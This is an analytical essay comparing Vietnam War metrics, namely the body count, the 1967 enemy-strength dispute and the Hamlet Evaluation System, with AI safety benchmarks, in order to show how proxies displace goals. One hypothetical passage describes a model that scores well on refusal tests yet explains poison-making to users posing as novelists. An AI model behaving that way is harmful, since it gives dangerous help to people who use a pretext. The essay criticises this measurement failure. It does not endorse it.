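# How measurable proxies can displace unmeasurable goals in tracking AI safety progress

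## What it means for a measure to displace a goal

Organizations often want things they cannot observe directly, such as a secure country or a machine that does no harm. They instead count something related, report the count and use it to make decisions. The measure has displaced the goal when they keep basing decisions on the count despite evidence that it does not track progress toward the goal.

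In the autumn of 1966, American troops swept through Tay Ninh province, north-west of Saigon, in Operation Attleboro. They reported 1,016 enemy casualties, and the general who ran most of the fighting was very pleased (Daddis, *No Sure Victory*, 2009). The enemy withdrew towards Cambodia but came back once the Americans had gone, with their political hold on the province unbroken. In a hypothetical but typical AI case, a company gives its new model a thousand requests for help with things like making a poison. The model refuses 990, so the company reports a refusal score of 99 percent. The company wants to know whether the model will help anyone do serious harm once millions of people are using it, but the thousand requests cover only a small part of what those people might ask and how they might ask it.

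The Vietnam War set communist North Vietnam and its southern allies, the insurgents Americans called the Vietcong, against the Republic of Vietnam in the south and the United States. The United States wanted a non-communist South Vietnam that could survive on its own. It had advisers there from 1950, sent ground combat troops in 1965, and withdrew them by 1973. The South fell two years later. Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, ran the war in the South and the reporting on it. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, was a former president of the Ford Motor Company who had made a career of managing by numbers. Numbers mattered more than usual in this war because it had no front line. Daddis points out that commanders could track their progress by ground taken after the Normandy landings of 1944, but in Vietnam holding ground no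 longer meant winning. MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports counted enemy dead along with many other things, from air sorties to the security of roads.

People who track AI safety also cannot easily observe what they care about. They want AI systems that do no serious harm, but many of the harms they fear most have not happened yet or would happen out of sight. So researchers build safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, and treat the results as a measure of a model's safety. The refusal score is one such measure. Outside groups publish scorecards that grade companies on their safety practices. The companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies describing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks and some laws contain thresholds, which are indicator values at which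 a company commitment or a legal duty begins. For example, a company might promise to hold back any model that passes a certain test of hacking skill until it has added protections.

### From proxy to target

A goal is the state of the world an organization wants. A proxy is something countable that stands in for a goal nobody can observe directly. When someone regularly reports the proxy to decision-makers, it becomes an indicator. When they attach reward, blame, permission or resources to it, it becomes a target.

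The same measure can serve first as a proxy, then as an indicator, and finally as a target. Suppose an engineer writes a thousand requests for help with poisoning someone, to test whether last week's training made a model more willing to assist. The share of requests the model refuses is a proxy for that willingness, and a rough one is enough. The engineer's manager likes the score and puts it on a monthly chart for the executives, which makes it an indicator. A year later it becomes a target, when the executives rule that no model may go on sale with a score below 98 percent and tie the safety team's bonus to the same figure. The requests haven't changed, but many more people now have a reason to care about the score, and a mistake in it has far more serious consequences. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) notes a similar shift in Vietnam, where the count of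 enemy dead went from an estimate of the other side's losses to a way of rating individual battalions.

The computer scientist Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, uses "migration" for this kind of move, in which people carry a number from one use to another without checking that it is good enough for the new one. A measure used as a compass only has to point builders in the right direction, while one used as a certificate has to justify trust in an absolute level, which is much harder to establish. Koyejo's best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a standard benchmark in that field. The accuracy of existing models fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. The old scores were therefore a good guide to which of two models was better, but a badly wrong estimate of their error rates. Koyejo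 warns that rankings can change too, particularly when some developers train towards the test more than others.

Mistakes in the two uses also affect different people. A builder misled by a rough score usually loses some training time. When an unready system is released because of a bad certificate, the people harmed are usually users who had no part in the measuring.

### Error, gaming, surrogation and displacement

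Writers on this subject often run several different failures together, and the remedies for them are not the same.

A count can be wrong even when everyone is trying to be honest. In the jungle of Tay Ninh, two units could count the same body, or an officer could record a possible kill as a certain one. Daddis lists double-counting and difficult terrain alongside deliberate exaggeration, and nobody can tell from the total how much each contributed to the error.

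Gaming means raising an indicator, through false reports or altered effort, without advancing the goal. Campbell took an example from research on American police departments, whose superiors judged them by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Some departments did not record citizens' complaints until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which raised the clearance rate. The researcher who described this practice believed that many of the confessions were false.

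Surrogation happens when people come to believe that the measure is the goal. It is hard to see from outside. Campbell's paper also describes a school experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. In their defense, they argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. This was surrogation if they believed their own argument, but they may have been making an excuse for knowingly gaming the test.

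Displacement concerns decisions, and it can happen without any of the other three. Suppose the company with the refusal score of 99 percent counted accurately, nobody coached the model on the thousand requests, and every executive would agree that refusing them is not the same as being safe. The support team has also sent the executives transcripts in which the model explained how to make a poison to users who claimed to be writing a novel. If the executives release the model anyway because it cleared 98 percent, the score has displaced the goal. Gaming can also happen without displacement, as when a commander knows that subordinates pad their figures and discounts them accordingly.

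### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s bear on why measures become unreliable once people use them to guide decisions. The first came from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account evidently by Goodhart. But the breakdowns looked worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

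Goodhart had seen one such failure himself at the Bank of England. Around 1970, he and other economists there estimated an equation linking the amount of money Britons held to incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for dropping direct limits on lending. Once the limits were gone, banks competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, and the broad money supply grew much faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart attributed much of this faster growth to the rule change, which had altered the behaviour the equation described, though critics blamed loose policy.

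At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart generalized this experience into a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which printed the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to mention the law. In his first-person account, Goodhart describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

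FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, traces the best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by Strathern on audit in British universities rather than to Goodhart. Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart wrote that statistical relationships "tend" to fail, which leaves room for targets that work. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people now use the term so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous.

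Economists usually explain the law by saying that the people under control change their behavior when the rules change. The first-person account adds that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own conduct, or ignore manipulation of the figure that they notice, to claim success. This addition bears more directly on displacement because it attributes the failure to the people who use the number to make decisions.

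Campbell's law covers public statistics. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it tracks. The first claim is about the number, as Goodhart's law is, but the second is about the work being measured, which Goodhart's wording doesn't cover. For example, a police force that chases its clearance rate ends up with less reliable statistics and worse justice.

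One of Campbell's illustrations compares vote counts with census figures in Chicago. People trusted the census and suspected the vote counts, even though the vote counting had far more elaborate precautions. Campbell explained that votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. This example covers only one city, and Campbell described the evidence for the law as "predominantly anecdotal". The law is usually dated to its journal publication in 1979, but an earlier draft lists one of Campbell's own articles as due "probably 1975". The idea is therefore about as old as Goodhart's, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell arguably has the better claim to priority.

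### The McNamara fallacy

Both laws start from a number that people already use. Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster and market researcher, described a four-step fallacy that can begin earlier, when people choose what to count. First, they measure whatever is easy to measure, which he considered fine "as far as it goes". Second, they disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value, which he called "artificial and misleading". Third, they presume that what is hard to measure can't be very important, which he called "blindness". Fourth, they say that it doesn't exist, which he called "suicide".

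Citations of the passage differ on its date and source. Some give 1972 and a business study called *Corporate Priorities*. But Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* places it on page 26 of the 15 November 1971 issue of *Sales Management*, in the article "Interpreting the New Life Styles", so 1972 is too late. The article probably followed a speech. Some references cite "The New Odds", which Yankelovich reportedly gave to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. Circumstantial evidence is consistent with that date. Nason and Armstrong (1972), in *Role Conflict*, mention a Yankelovich speech to the club, and an archive in Rochester lists another talk to the club on the same day, Zornow's *The Meaning of Marketing* (1971).

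The example behind the name "McNamara fallacy" came from the car industry, although the name suggests a verdict on the Vietnam War. Jono's newsletter post *The McNamara Fallacy* reports that Yankelovich had done research for Ford when McNamara was there, some of it statistical and some of it on what small cars meant to people. During the assessment, the findings about meaning were dropped and the less significant statistics were kept. Yankelovich's phrase therefore describes a habit well, but it is not evidence about how anyone ran the war.

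### A test for displacement

Almost every measure is flawed, and after a lost war any flawed measure can look in hindsight like a cause of the defeat. A claim that a measure displaced a goal therefore has to identify a particular decision, give some reason to think the decision followed the measure, and show that the people who made it had access to contrary evidence about the goal at the time.

On the facts above, Attleboro does not pass the test. The casualty count was misleading, but according to Daddis, few American commanders realized at the time that the Vietcong's political hold on Tay Ninh had survived. MACV already knew that enemy dead were a poor measure of progress in this kind of war, but that general doubt was not evidence about conditions in the province. Attleboro would pass if an adviser in Tay Ninh had told headquarters that the Vietcong were back in charge of the villages,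 and headquarters had then ordered more such sweeps because of the count.

The hardest part is often showing that the indicator led to the decision. The executives might have released the model because a rival was about to release one, and cited the 99 percent score afterwards. If so, the score was only an excuse, and a stricter benchmark would not have stopped them.

The test also misses organizations that have no contrary evidence to ignore because they never look for it. People who have reached Yankelovich's fourth step will not look. Such an organization may be in more danger than one that collects awkward reports and overrules them. When the test fails for lack of contrary evidence, it is worth asking whether anyone tried to find some.

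## The body count in the Vietnam War

MACV counted enemy dead because it had no other way to check whether it was meeting one of the objectives Washington had given it. In February 1966, President Lyndon Johnson met South Vietnam's leaders in Honolulu, and General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV, left with six objectives for the year (Daddis, 2019, *Planning for a War in Paradise*). Some concerned people and territory, such as raising the share of the population living in secure areas to 60 percent and opening half of the critical roads and railroads. The last was to wear down enemy forces, by the end of the year, at least as fast as they could put men in the field.

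Daddis thinks historians have made too much of that last objective. Westmoreland's plans also covered pacification, the effort to bring villages under the government's protection and control, but he put attrition of the enemy ahead of any major push for it. Daddis quotes Westmoreland's intelligence chief as saying, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted."

### The crossover point

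Officers called the moment when enemy losses overtook replacements the crossover point. For any month, let L be the enemy's permanent losses, R the men recruited inside South Vietnam, and I the men arriving from North Vietnam, whom the Americans called infiltrators. The enemy has passed the crossover point when

L > R + I

From then on, the enemy's total strength shrinks each month by the difference between the two sides. To know whether this was happening, and how much it mattered, MACV needed to know five things:

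- how many enemy soldiers had really died, along with those captured, those who had deserted and those too badly wounded to return
- who the dead were, since a farmer counted as a guerrilla adds to L without costing the enemy a soldier
- how many men the Vietcong were recruiting, often in villages the government did not control
- how many men were coming down the jungle trails from the North
- how large the whole force was, which determines how long attrition would take. If losses exceeded replacements by 5,000 a month, a force of 285,000 would be gone in under five years, but a force of 500,000 would last more than eight.

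The body count helped with the first of these and hardly at all with the rest.

The estimates of the time were not promising. In *NIE 14.3 66* (1966), American intelligence analysts judged that the Vietcong could recruit and train 7,000 to 10,000 men a month, and that 55,000 to 75,000 more would come from the North that year. The total is about 11,600 to 16,300 replacements a month. HistoryNet's *In the war’s biggest operation, Westmoreland won his ‘big unit’ campaign* puts communist battle deaths in 1966 at about 5,000 a month. Losses (L) also include prisoners, deserters and the disabled, but these would have had to outnumber the dead for losses to match replacements.

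By the spring of 1967 the Americans were reporting 1,500 to 2,000 enemy killed a week, and Westmoreland believed that the crossover had come in March. Yet MACV was still predicting in mid-1967 that it would come soon, according to *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the CIA's history of its part in the war. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and nobody had good enough figures to tell which was right.

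The enemy could also increase its replacements as its losses rose. The 1966 analysts had already pointed out that if losses outran recruitment in the South, the communists might send more men from the North. Johnson raised the same problem in April 1967, when he asked Westmoreland, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?" According to *Crossover Points*, Westmoreland replied that with a little over two more divisions the war might still take three more years, possibly longer.

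### Operation Attleboro

Operation Attleboro, a sweep through Tay Ninh province in the autumn of 1966, was meant to increase enemy losses. Its main target was the Vietcong's 9th Division, which had held its own against local American forces for months. MACV argued that pacification could begin in earnest once that division was destroyed.

A newly arrived American brigade began searching for bases and supplies on 14 September and met little resistance for weeks. On 3 November it unexpectedly ran into the division's leading reconnaissance company and came under machine-gun and rocket fire in dense jungle. Major General William DePuy took command of the battle, and brigades from two more divisions quickly joined it. On 6 November artillery and B-52 bombers struck suspected enemy positions, and the Americans reported 170 enemy casualties, with one American killed and 23 wounded. By the time the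 operation ended on 24 November, Daddis records, 21 American and South Vietnamese infantry battalions had taken part and aircraft had dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. That is about twelve tons for each of the 1,016 casualties the Americans reported.

After the first week of November the Vietcong refused to fight, and the body count recorded neither their withdrawal nor their return. A unit that slipped away left no bodies, so its departure looked much like its destruction in the figures. When it came back to a district the Americans had left, there was no battle and so nothing to count. Someone living in Tay Ninh could have told MACV who was running the villages that December, but the body count did not include that information.

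The division did suffer heavy casualties, though. According to HistoryNet, its regiments were widely scattered in the late winter of 1967 and were taking in replacements for those losses. DePuy had good reason to think the division was badly hurt, but the body count did not account for the replacements.

The enemy often decided whether there would be a fight. Weapons and Warfare, a popular military history site, says that the communists chose the time, place and duration of about three-quarters of all encounters. That figure needs a better source, but it is consistent with General DePuy's later recollection that he hit more "dry holes" than expected and that the Vietcong "controlled the battle better".

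The monthly body count partly measured the enemy's own choices. It could fall because communist units were close to collapse or because they were resting and recruiting, and it could rise because American tactics were working or because the enemy had gone on the offensive. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, considers this a worse problem than any miscounting. Askonas writes that the Americans vastly underestimated both the casualties the enemy would accept and the enemy's ability to limit them by staying out of reach.

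### How the count became a target

Askonas also defends MACV's headquarters against the charge that it cared only about bodies. It collected more than 180 measures, and Westmoreland knew the count's limits. Small infantry patrols had the most room to inflate their figures, but artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the reported dead, and assessments of those deaths were more careful. Askonas puts the overall error at no more than 15 or 20 percent. Defense Department officials thought the official total of 950,765 enemy dead between 1965 and 1974 should be reduced by about 30 percent. Even the smaller error could matter a great deal near the crossover point, where an overcount of a fifth is enough to make a growing enemy force look like a shrinking one.

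The pressure was greatest in the field. Officers usually held a command for six or twelve months, which was too short to rebuild a district or win support for the government. But they could raise the body count in that time, and their superiors judged them by it. The officers supplied the figures themselves. In a 1970 Army study, junior officers described receiving quotas and orders to recount until the numbers were high enough. Chuck Hagel, a sergeant in the war and later secretary of defense, recalled that commanders used the count as "the metric and measurement of how successful you were".

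A commander could game this system without lying, by spending the available time and helicopters on missions likely to produce bodies and leaving pacification to others. Daddis remarks that the count made sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands. But in the Mekong Delta, which produced the war's most notorious body count, he considered it little use for judging whether a village was freeing itself from the insurgents.

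The American 9th Infantry Division fought Operation Speedy Express from December 1968 to May 1969 under Major General Julian Ewell. The division claimed 10,899 enemy killed and 2,579 captured, but it recovered only 748 weapons, or about one for every fifteen claimed kills. That ratio does not prove that the dead were civilians, because guerrillas often carried off the weapons of their dead and some of their helpers were unarmed. But an Army inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of those people died and the division counted every one of them as enemy, civilians would have made up between 46 and 64 percent of its claimed kills. Neither condition is certain, because "casualties" can include the wounded and some dead civilians may never have entered the count.

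Pacification officials were furious with Ewell and said his methods had undone years of their work. General Creighton Abrams, who had replaced Westmoreland in 1968, promoted Ewell and gave him a larger command. According to Daddis, Abrams believed that the population's security was the proper measure of progress, but he never changed MACV's metrics to match.

Ewell's promotion is closer than Attleboro to a case of displacement, because it was a specific decision and people who knew the delta were saying that the goal had moved further away. But Askonas does not establish that Abrams heard their complaints before he promoted Ewell, or that he promoted him for the kills rather than for energy or some other quality.

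Ewell defended the body count in *Sharpening the Combat Edge: The Use of Analysis to Reinforce Military Judgment*, which the Army published in 1974. He wrote it with Ira Hunt, who had served under him in the division. They argued that the division had learned through careful analysis of operations to find and fight the enemy more efficiently, and that constant pressure on Vietcong units was what allowed pacification to go forward.

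The first part of this defense is somewhat persuasive, because a commander choosing between night ambushes and daylight sweeps needs some result to compare, and enemy losses are an obvious one. Used this way, the count is a compass in Koyejo's sense, though it misleads if one tactic kills more bystanders than the other. The second part is a claim about what happened in the villages afterwards, which even accurate kill figures cannot support.

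### What the generals thought

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army brigadier general who had run operations analysis at MACV, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam and promised them anonymity. Of those who replied, 55 percent called the kill ratio (enemy killed for each American or allied death) a "misleading device to estimate progress", and 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated".

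Kinnard approached 173 generals, a number that later accounts sometimes give as the size of his survey. Frank Jones of the Army War College reports in *Post-War Truth Telling* that 64 percent completed the questionnaire, or about 111 people. Even if every general who didn't respond believed the counts were sound, 39 percent of all those approached would still have called them often inflated.

Some of the generals added comments, which History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces. One wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" from command. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. A third had never believed or trusted one division commander's reports. That last comment suggests that some superiors knew about the gaming and privately allowed for it, but this didn't help anyone further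 up who saw only the total.

The generals answered after American troops had come home from an unpopular war, when it was easy to blame the numbers. But they were criticizing a system they had helped run, which makes their answers harder to dismiss.

### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

A count of the dead means little without an estimate of how many enemies are left. MACV and the CIA argued for most of 1967 over that estimate, which soldiers call the order of battle. The fullest account is the CIA's own history, which gives one side of the dispute but also criticizes CIA headquarters.

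The two sides largely agreed about the enemy's regular units but disagreed about the irregulars, who included guerrillas, village self-defense forces, secret self-defense forces and groups known as assault youth. MACV put the irregulars at 100,000 to 120,000. George Allen, a CIA analyst who had earlier worked for military intelligence, recognized the number as a "guesstimate" his team had made in Saigon early in 1962. CIA analysts working from captured documents, the most persistent of whom was Sam Adams, thought the figure was more like 250,000 to 300,000, which would bring the enemy's total strength to around half a million.

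By then MACV had been claiming heavy enemy losses for years. A sudden jump in the estimate of enemy strength, even one due entirely to better bookkeeping, would have confused the crossover calculation and embarrassed the government. Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, explained the problem in a cable of 20 August. Counting the two self-defense categories would give a total of 420,000 to 431,000, but the press had been given a figure of about 299,000. Abrams wanted both categories left out because he expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion".

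In September, George Carver, who handled Vietnam for CIA director Richard Helms, took a team to Saigon to settle the matter. MACV's officers would not accept any total above 298,000, and Carver cabled home that they were clearly under orders to stay below 300,000. The colonel who ran MACV's order-of-battle section had told Allen the same in July, and had privately agreed with the estimate of 500,000. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program, reportedly told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point" because a higher one would leak and cause a public disaster.

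Carver gave way after three days. The deal of 14 September put the enemy's military strength at 249,000, listed 85,000 political organizers separately, and gave no number for the self-defense forces and assault youth. Adams called the proceedings "rug bazaar bargaining". Participants still disagree about whether Helms ordered the concession. In 1992 Helms said he did not remember any such order, but that the agencies had needed an agreed figure and it had not mattered which one.

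The agreed figure then fell again before it reached the president.

| Date | Estimate of enemy strength | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | 285,000 to 305,000 | National intelligence estimate |
| May 1967 | 292,000 | MACV |
| May 1967 | About 500,000 | CIA |
| September 1967 | 249,000, plus 85,000 political organizers | Saigon agreement |
| November 1967 | 188,000 to 208,000 | National intelligence estimate |

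The enemy's reported strength fell by about a third in the sixteen months between the two national estimates, but much of that fall came from the change in categories. The November document explained the change and acknowledged that the enemy's full military and political organization was considerably larger, but only in the discussion section. The low total appeared in the conclusions at the front. A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy saw "the strength of his forces steadily declining".

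MACV had arguments for leaving the irregulars out. Part-time village fighters were hard to classify, good intelligence about them was scarce, and MACV considered them militarily unimportant. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence, who approved the compromise, thought the evidence was too "spongy" to insist on the higher figure. The lower number might have been a reasonable choice if the dispute had been only about definitions. But Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended it in Saigon, admitted years later that he had not believed it, and two other former MACV intelligence officers testified in a 1984 libel trial that the ceiling had been artificial.

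Dropping these people from the total created another problem, because a village militiaman killed in an American sweep could still be included in the body count as an enemy soldier. His death would then help to show that the enemy force was shrinking, although he had never been counted as part of that force.

This was gaming by headquarters, although platoons usually get the blame for bad numbers. It is less clear whether the low estimate also displaced the goal. The estimate certainly shaped what officials told the public, but McNamara already doubted MACV's reports and had asked the CIA for independent assessments that April.

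### What the Tet offensive settled

On 30 January 1968, during the lunar new year holiday of Tet, communist forces attacked throughout South Vietnam. Within two days they had struck 39 of its 44 provincial capitals and Saigon, where they got into the grounds of the American embassy. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Johnson that the attacks had "nearly succeeded in a dozen places".

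Local and irregular forces played a large part in the Tet offensive, which badly damaged the claim that they did not matter but did not show how many there were. Carver argued afterwards that the agreed figures must have been roughly right because the enemy had been unable to follow up the attacks. That is also weak evidence, since an army can run out of supplies, leaders or momentum while it still has plenty of men. The intelligence agencies nevertheless raised their estimates toward the CIA's figures after the offensive. On 15 February, Carver's own office told Helms that MACV's bookkeeping had been designed "more to maximize the appearance of progress" than to give a full picture.

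The low estimate only partly explains the surprise. An official review that spring found that estimates of attrition, infiltration and recruitment had "degraded our image of the enemy". But most of the CIA's Vietnam analysts still believed the higher totals, and their headquarters missed the offensive too. The agency's Saigon station had sent three warnings in November and December. Carver, who had argued for half a million the previous spring, forwarded the second to the White House with a note in which he called its assumptions questionable. The analysts in Washington expected the enemy to continue a long, limited war, and a better count would not have corrected that expectation.

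In the weeks after Tet, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency jointly studied North Vietnam's capacity to replace its losses. They found that the supply of manpower did not limit its ability to continue the war. If that was right, the Americans could not have reached the crossover point, where enemy losses exceed replacements, at any rate of killing they had achieved, and even an accurate body count would not have shown this.

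## The Hamlet Evaluation System

In October 1966, McNamara asked the CIA for a way to measure progress in the countryside. From January 1967, American advisers used the resulting Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) to give monthly grades to South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that make up its villages. These grades were more relevant to the American goal than the body count was, because South Vietnam could hardly survive on its own unless its government controlled the villages and people there had some reason to support it.

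Young (2017) writes in *Computing War Narratives* that McNamara made his request on a Monday and approved the CIA's proposal that Friday. According to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, a team of three, including George Allen of the CIA, then designed and programmed the system in two weeks.

### How a hamlet got its grade

District advisers, usually Army officers working alongside a Vietnamese district chief, made the initial ratings. South Vietnam had 235 districts and 11,355 hamlets on file in 1967, or about 48 hamlets per district. Each month the adviser filled in a worksheet for every hamlet, grading it from E (worst) to A (best) on 18 indicators. The nine security indicators covered the Vietcong's military and political activity and the strength of the government's defenses. The nine development indicators covered local administration, health, education, welfare and the economy.

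Written guidance described what each grade meant. On education, for example, a hamlet got an E if the government provided no schooling. It got a C if it had formal primary classes but at least a quarter of the children had not enrolled, and an A only if at least 90 percent of the children attended. The adviser also noted problems such as corruption and refugees, and stated how confident he was in his ratings. Hamlets that the Vietcong controlled got the label VC instead of grades.

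American staff at province headquarters reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where MACV put each hamlet's results on a single punch card. A computer counted an A as 5 points and an E as 1, then averaged the 18 scores into one grade. It also printed maps with a letter for each hamlet. Officials called people who lived in places graded A, B or C "relatively secure", and the national figure was their share of the total population.

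Averaging lost a lot of information. Suppose a hamlet gets a D (2 points) on all nine security items and a B (4 points) on all nine development items. Its average is

(9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 54 / 18 = 3.0

which is a C. A hamlet with a C on every item also averages 3.0. An official who saw only the overall grade could not tell the two apart, and both counted as relatively secure, although the first was one step from the bottom on every security item. A new clinic and a new school could make up for guerrillas on the road.

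The national percentage could also rise without any hamlet becoming safer. If 6,000 of a district's 10,000 people live in hamlets graded C or better, 60 percent count as relatively secure. If another 1,000 then flee a D hamlet for a town graded B, the figure rises to 70 percent even though no grade has changed. This mattered because the war displaced so many people. Belcher quotes Daddis's estimate that American ground operations and bombing had made roughly three million South Vietnamese homeless by 1967.

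### The 1968 reliability study

Within a year, MACV had an outside contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, check the ratings. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the study. Fieldwork began in August 1967, five months before Tet, and Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) delivered their *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* in May 1968.

They tested reliability, which is how closely different raters agree, whether or not they are right. They did not test validity, which is how well a score measures what it is said to measure, in this case pacification. Testing it would have required "some absolute criterion of truth", and without one they considered validity "impossible to prove".

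American teams interviewed the advisers in 40 districts, which were chosen to cover a range of conditions rather than to form a representative sample. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 citizens and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. About 82 percent of these hamlets were rated B or C. None were rated E or VC, because hamlets with those ratings were too dangerous to visit.

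The analysts used the HES criteria to turn the interviews into three sets of ratings, one based on what the citizens said, one on what the hamlet chiefs said, and one on the analysts' own judgment of both. They then calculated the correlation between each set and the advisers' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in the pattern of ratings, and 0 would mean none.

| Compared with the advisers' ratings | Overall | Security | Development |
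|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet citizens | .07 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Analysts | .23 | .53 | .14 |

Overall, what the citizens of a hamlet said barely predicted the grade their adviser had given it. Agreement was better on security, but even a correlation of .53 means that the two sets of ratings shared only about 28 percent of their variation. On development, the analysts' and advisers' ratings shared about 2 percent.

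Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound" for the country as a whole and down to the district level, pointing out that a large share of the hamlet averages fell within one letter grade of the adviser's. This argument is weak. By their own figures, the citizens' ratings came within one grade of the adviser's in 68.9 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 66.8 percent because most hamlets had a B or a C.

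The case is stronger for their conclusion that the HES was a reasonably reliable guide to security trends. As they pointed out, the comparison ratings were rough too, so the correlations probably understate how well the advisers did. Leaving out the worst hamlets would also tend to lower the correlations, since an adviser and a villager could probably agree on which hamlets the Vietcong controlled. An adviser who always rates hamlets half a grade too high can still notice when security gets worse. But the study compared ratings at one point in time, so it supports claims about trends only indirectly.

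Agreement varied widely by item. The analysts and the advisers agreed best about Vietcong military incidents (.535), the percentage of refugees (.427) and education (.389). Pool and colleagues suggested that agreement on education was relatively high because an adviser could count heads and classrooms. Agreement on self-help projects was only .061. On misconduct by friendly forces that had damaged relations with the villagers, agreement was slightly below zero, whether the advisers were compared with the citizens, the chiefs or the analysts. So the HES was least reliable on some of the items Washington could have used to judge whether its own side was losing the villagers' support.

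The form was part of the trouble, as seventy percent of advisers had difficulty translating what they saw into its terms. Some gave hamlets an E for medical care because no team had visited, even though the guidance allowed a higher grade for the good government clinic five kilometers away. Others complained that the form dealt with government programs and left out Catholic schools or a thriving private market. Several said they had no way to record whether people were loyal to the government.

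### Which advisers agreed with the analysts

In 20 of the 28 districts, the adviser's average rating was within one letter grade of the analysts'. In the other eight, it was higher in seven and lower in one. Pool and colleagues looked for what the 20 districts had in common.

| Situation in the district | Districts where the ratings agreed |
|---|---|
| Adviser had language training | 14 of 16 |
| Adviser had none | 6 of 12 |
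| Civilian adviser present | 9 of 9 |
| No civilian adviser | 11 of 19 |
| Fewer than 40 hamlets to rate | 9 of 10 |
| 40 to 79 hamlets | 9 of 13 |
| 80 hamlets or more | 2 of 5 |

These differences make sense, because an adviser who speaks some Vietnamese depends less on the district chief's interpreter, and a civilian may notice things about schools and markets that an infantry officer misses. Advisers with fewer hamlets could also see more of them. Only 16 of the 39 advisers in the study visited at least 80 percent of their hamlets, and 13 visited fewer than 60 percent, although Belcher describes advisers visiting every hamlet every month. The 39 advisers spent an average of 12.3 hours a month on the form, or about a quarter of an hour per hamlet in a district of average size.

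But the sample is so small that the result would look much weaker if two of the nine districts with a civilian had had the opposite result. The civilians may also have gone to districts that were easier to rate, and the researchers acknowledged that they had too few cases to control for a third factor. Their recommendations for more language training and more civilians were sensible, but the study supports them only modestly.

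Ten of the 11 advisers in their first three months agreed with the analysts, but only eight of the 13 who had been there more than seven months did, and most of the other five were more optimistic than the analysts. Long-serving advisers may have known things that a few interviews could not uncover, or they may have come to believe in programs they had spent months promoting. Pool and colleagues could not tell which from the study, so they proposed five or six detailed case studies of hamlets.

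### Career pressure and optimism

Pool and colleagues found little sign that advisers inflated their ratings, even though an improving district might make its adviser look good. Staff at province headquarters all denied using HES scores in efficiency reports, the Army's performance reviews. No adviser thought that his superior knew enough about the district to judge him by its ratings, and only one said that his superior's likely reaction affected the ratings he gave. Two of the 40 advisers reported pressure from a Vietnamese district chief, and both said they had resisted it.

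This evidence comes mostly from asking people whether they were honest. The interviews were anonymous, but an officer still may not admit to padding his figures or even notice that he does it. The researchers also found that month-to-month changes in ratings were mostly small, but in the province averages they printed, increases outnumbered decreases by more than five to one. Conditions may really have been improving in 1967, but Pool and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out that advisers were leaving declines unreported.

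The advisers were also more optimistic than the other raters about development, though not about security. An honest adviser might record that a program had started, while a villager noticed that it had not done much. Development made up half of the overall grade, so an adviser who rated every development item one grade too high would raise the hamlet's average by half a grade.

The most useful part of the study may be its advice about the future. In 1967 few people in the field used the HES. Three of the four regional headquarters paid it little attention, and most officers there used it mainly for briefings. Pool and colleagues expected the scores to become more prominent. They saw that the Army had no standard criteria for judging advisers and could easily start judging them by progress in the ratings, which would have turned the indicator into a target. They urged MACV to write criteria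 that stressed "candor and accuracy in reporting rather than progress", and added that province headquarters should not make advisers justify changes to their ratings.

They also suggested that an adviser put an asterisk beside any grade he had changed because he had learned more about the hamlet. Otherwise someone in Saigon might mistake a correction for progress, or the adviser might leave a wrong grade alone to avoid that confusion.

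### HES/70

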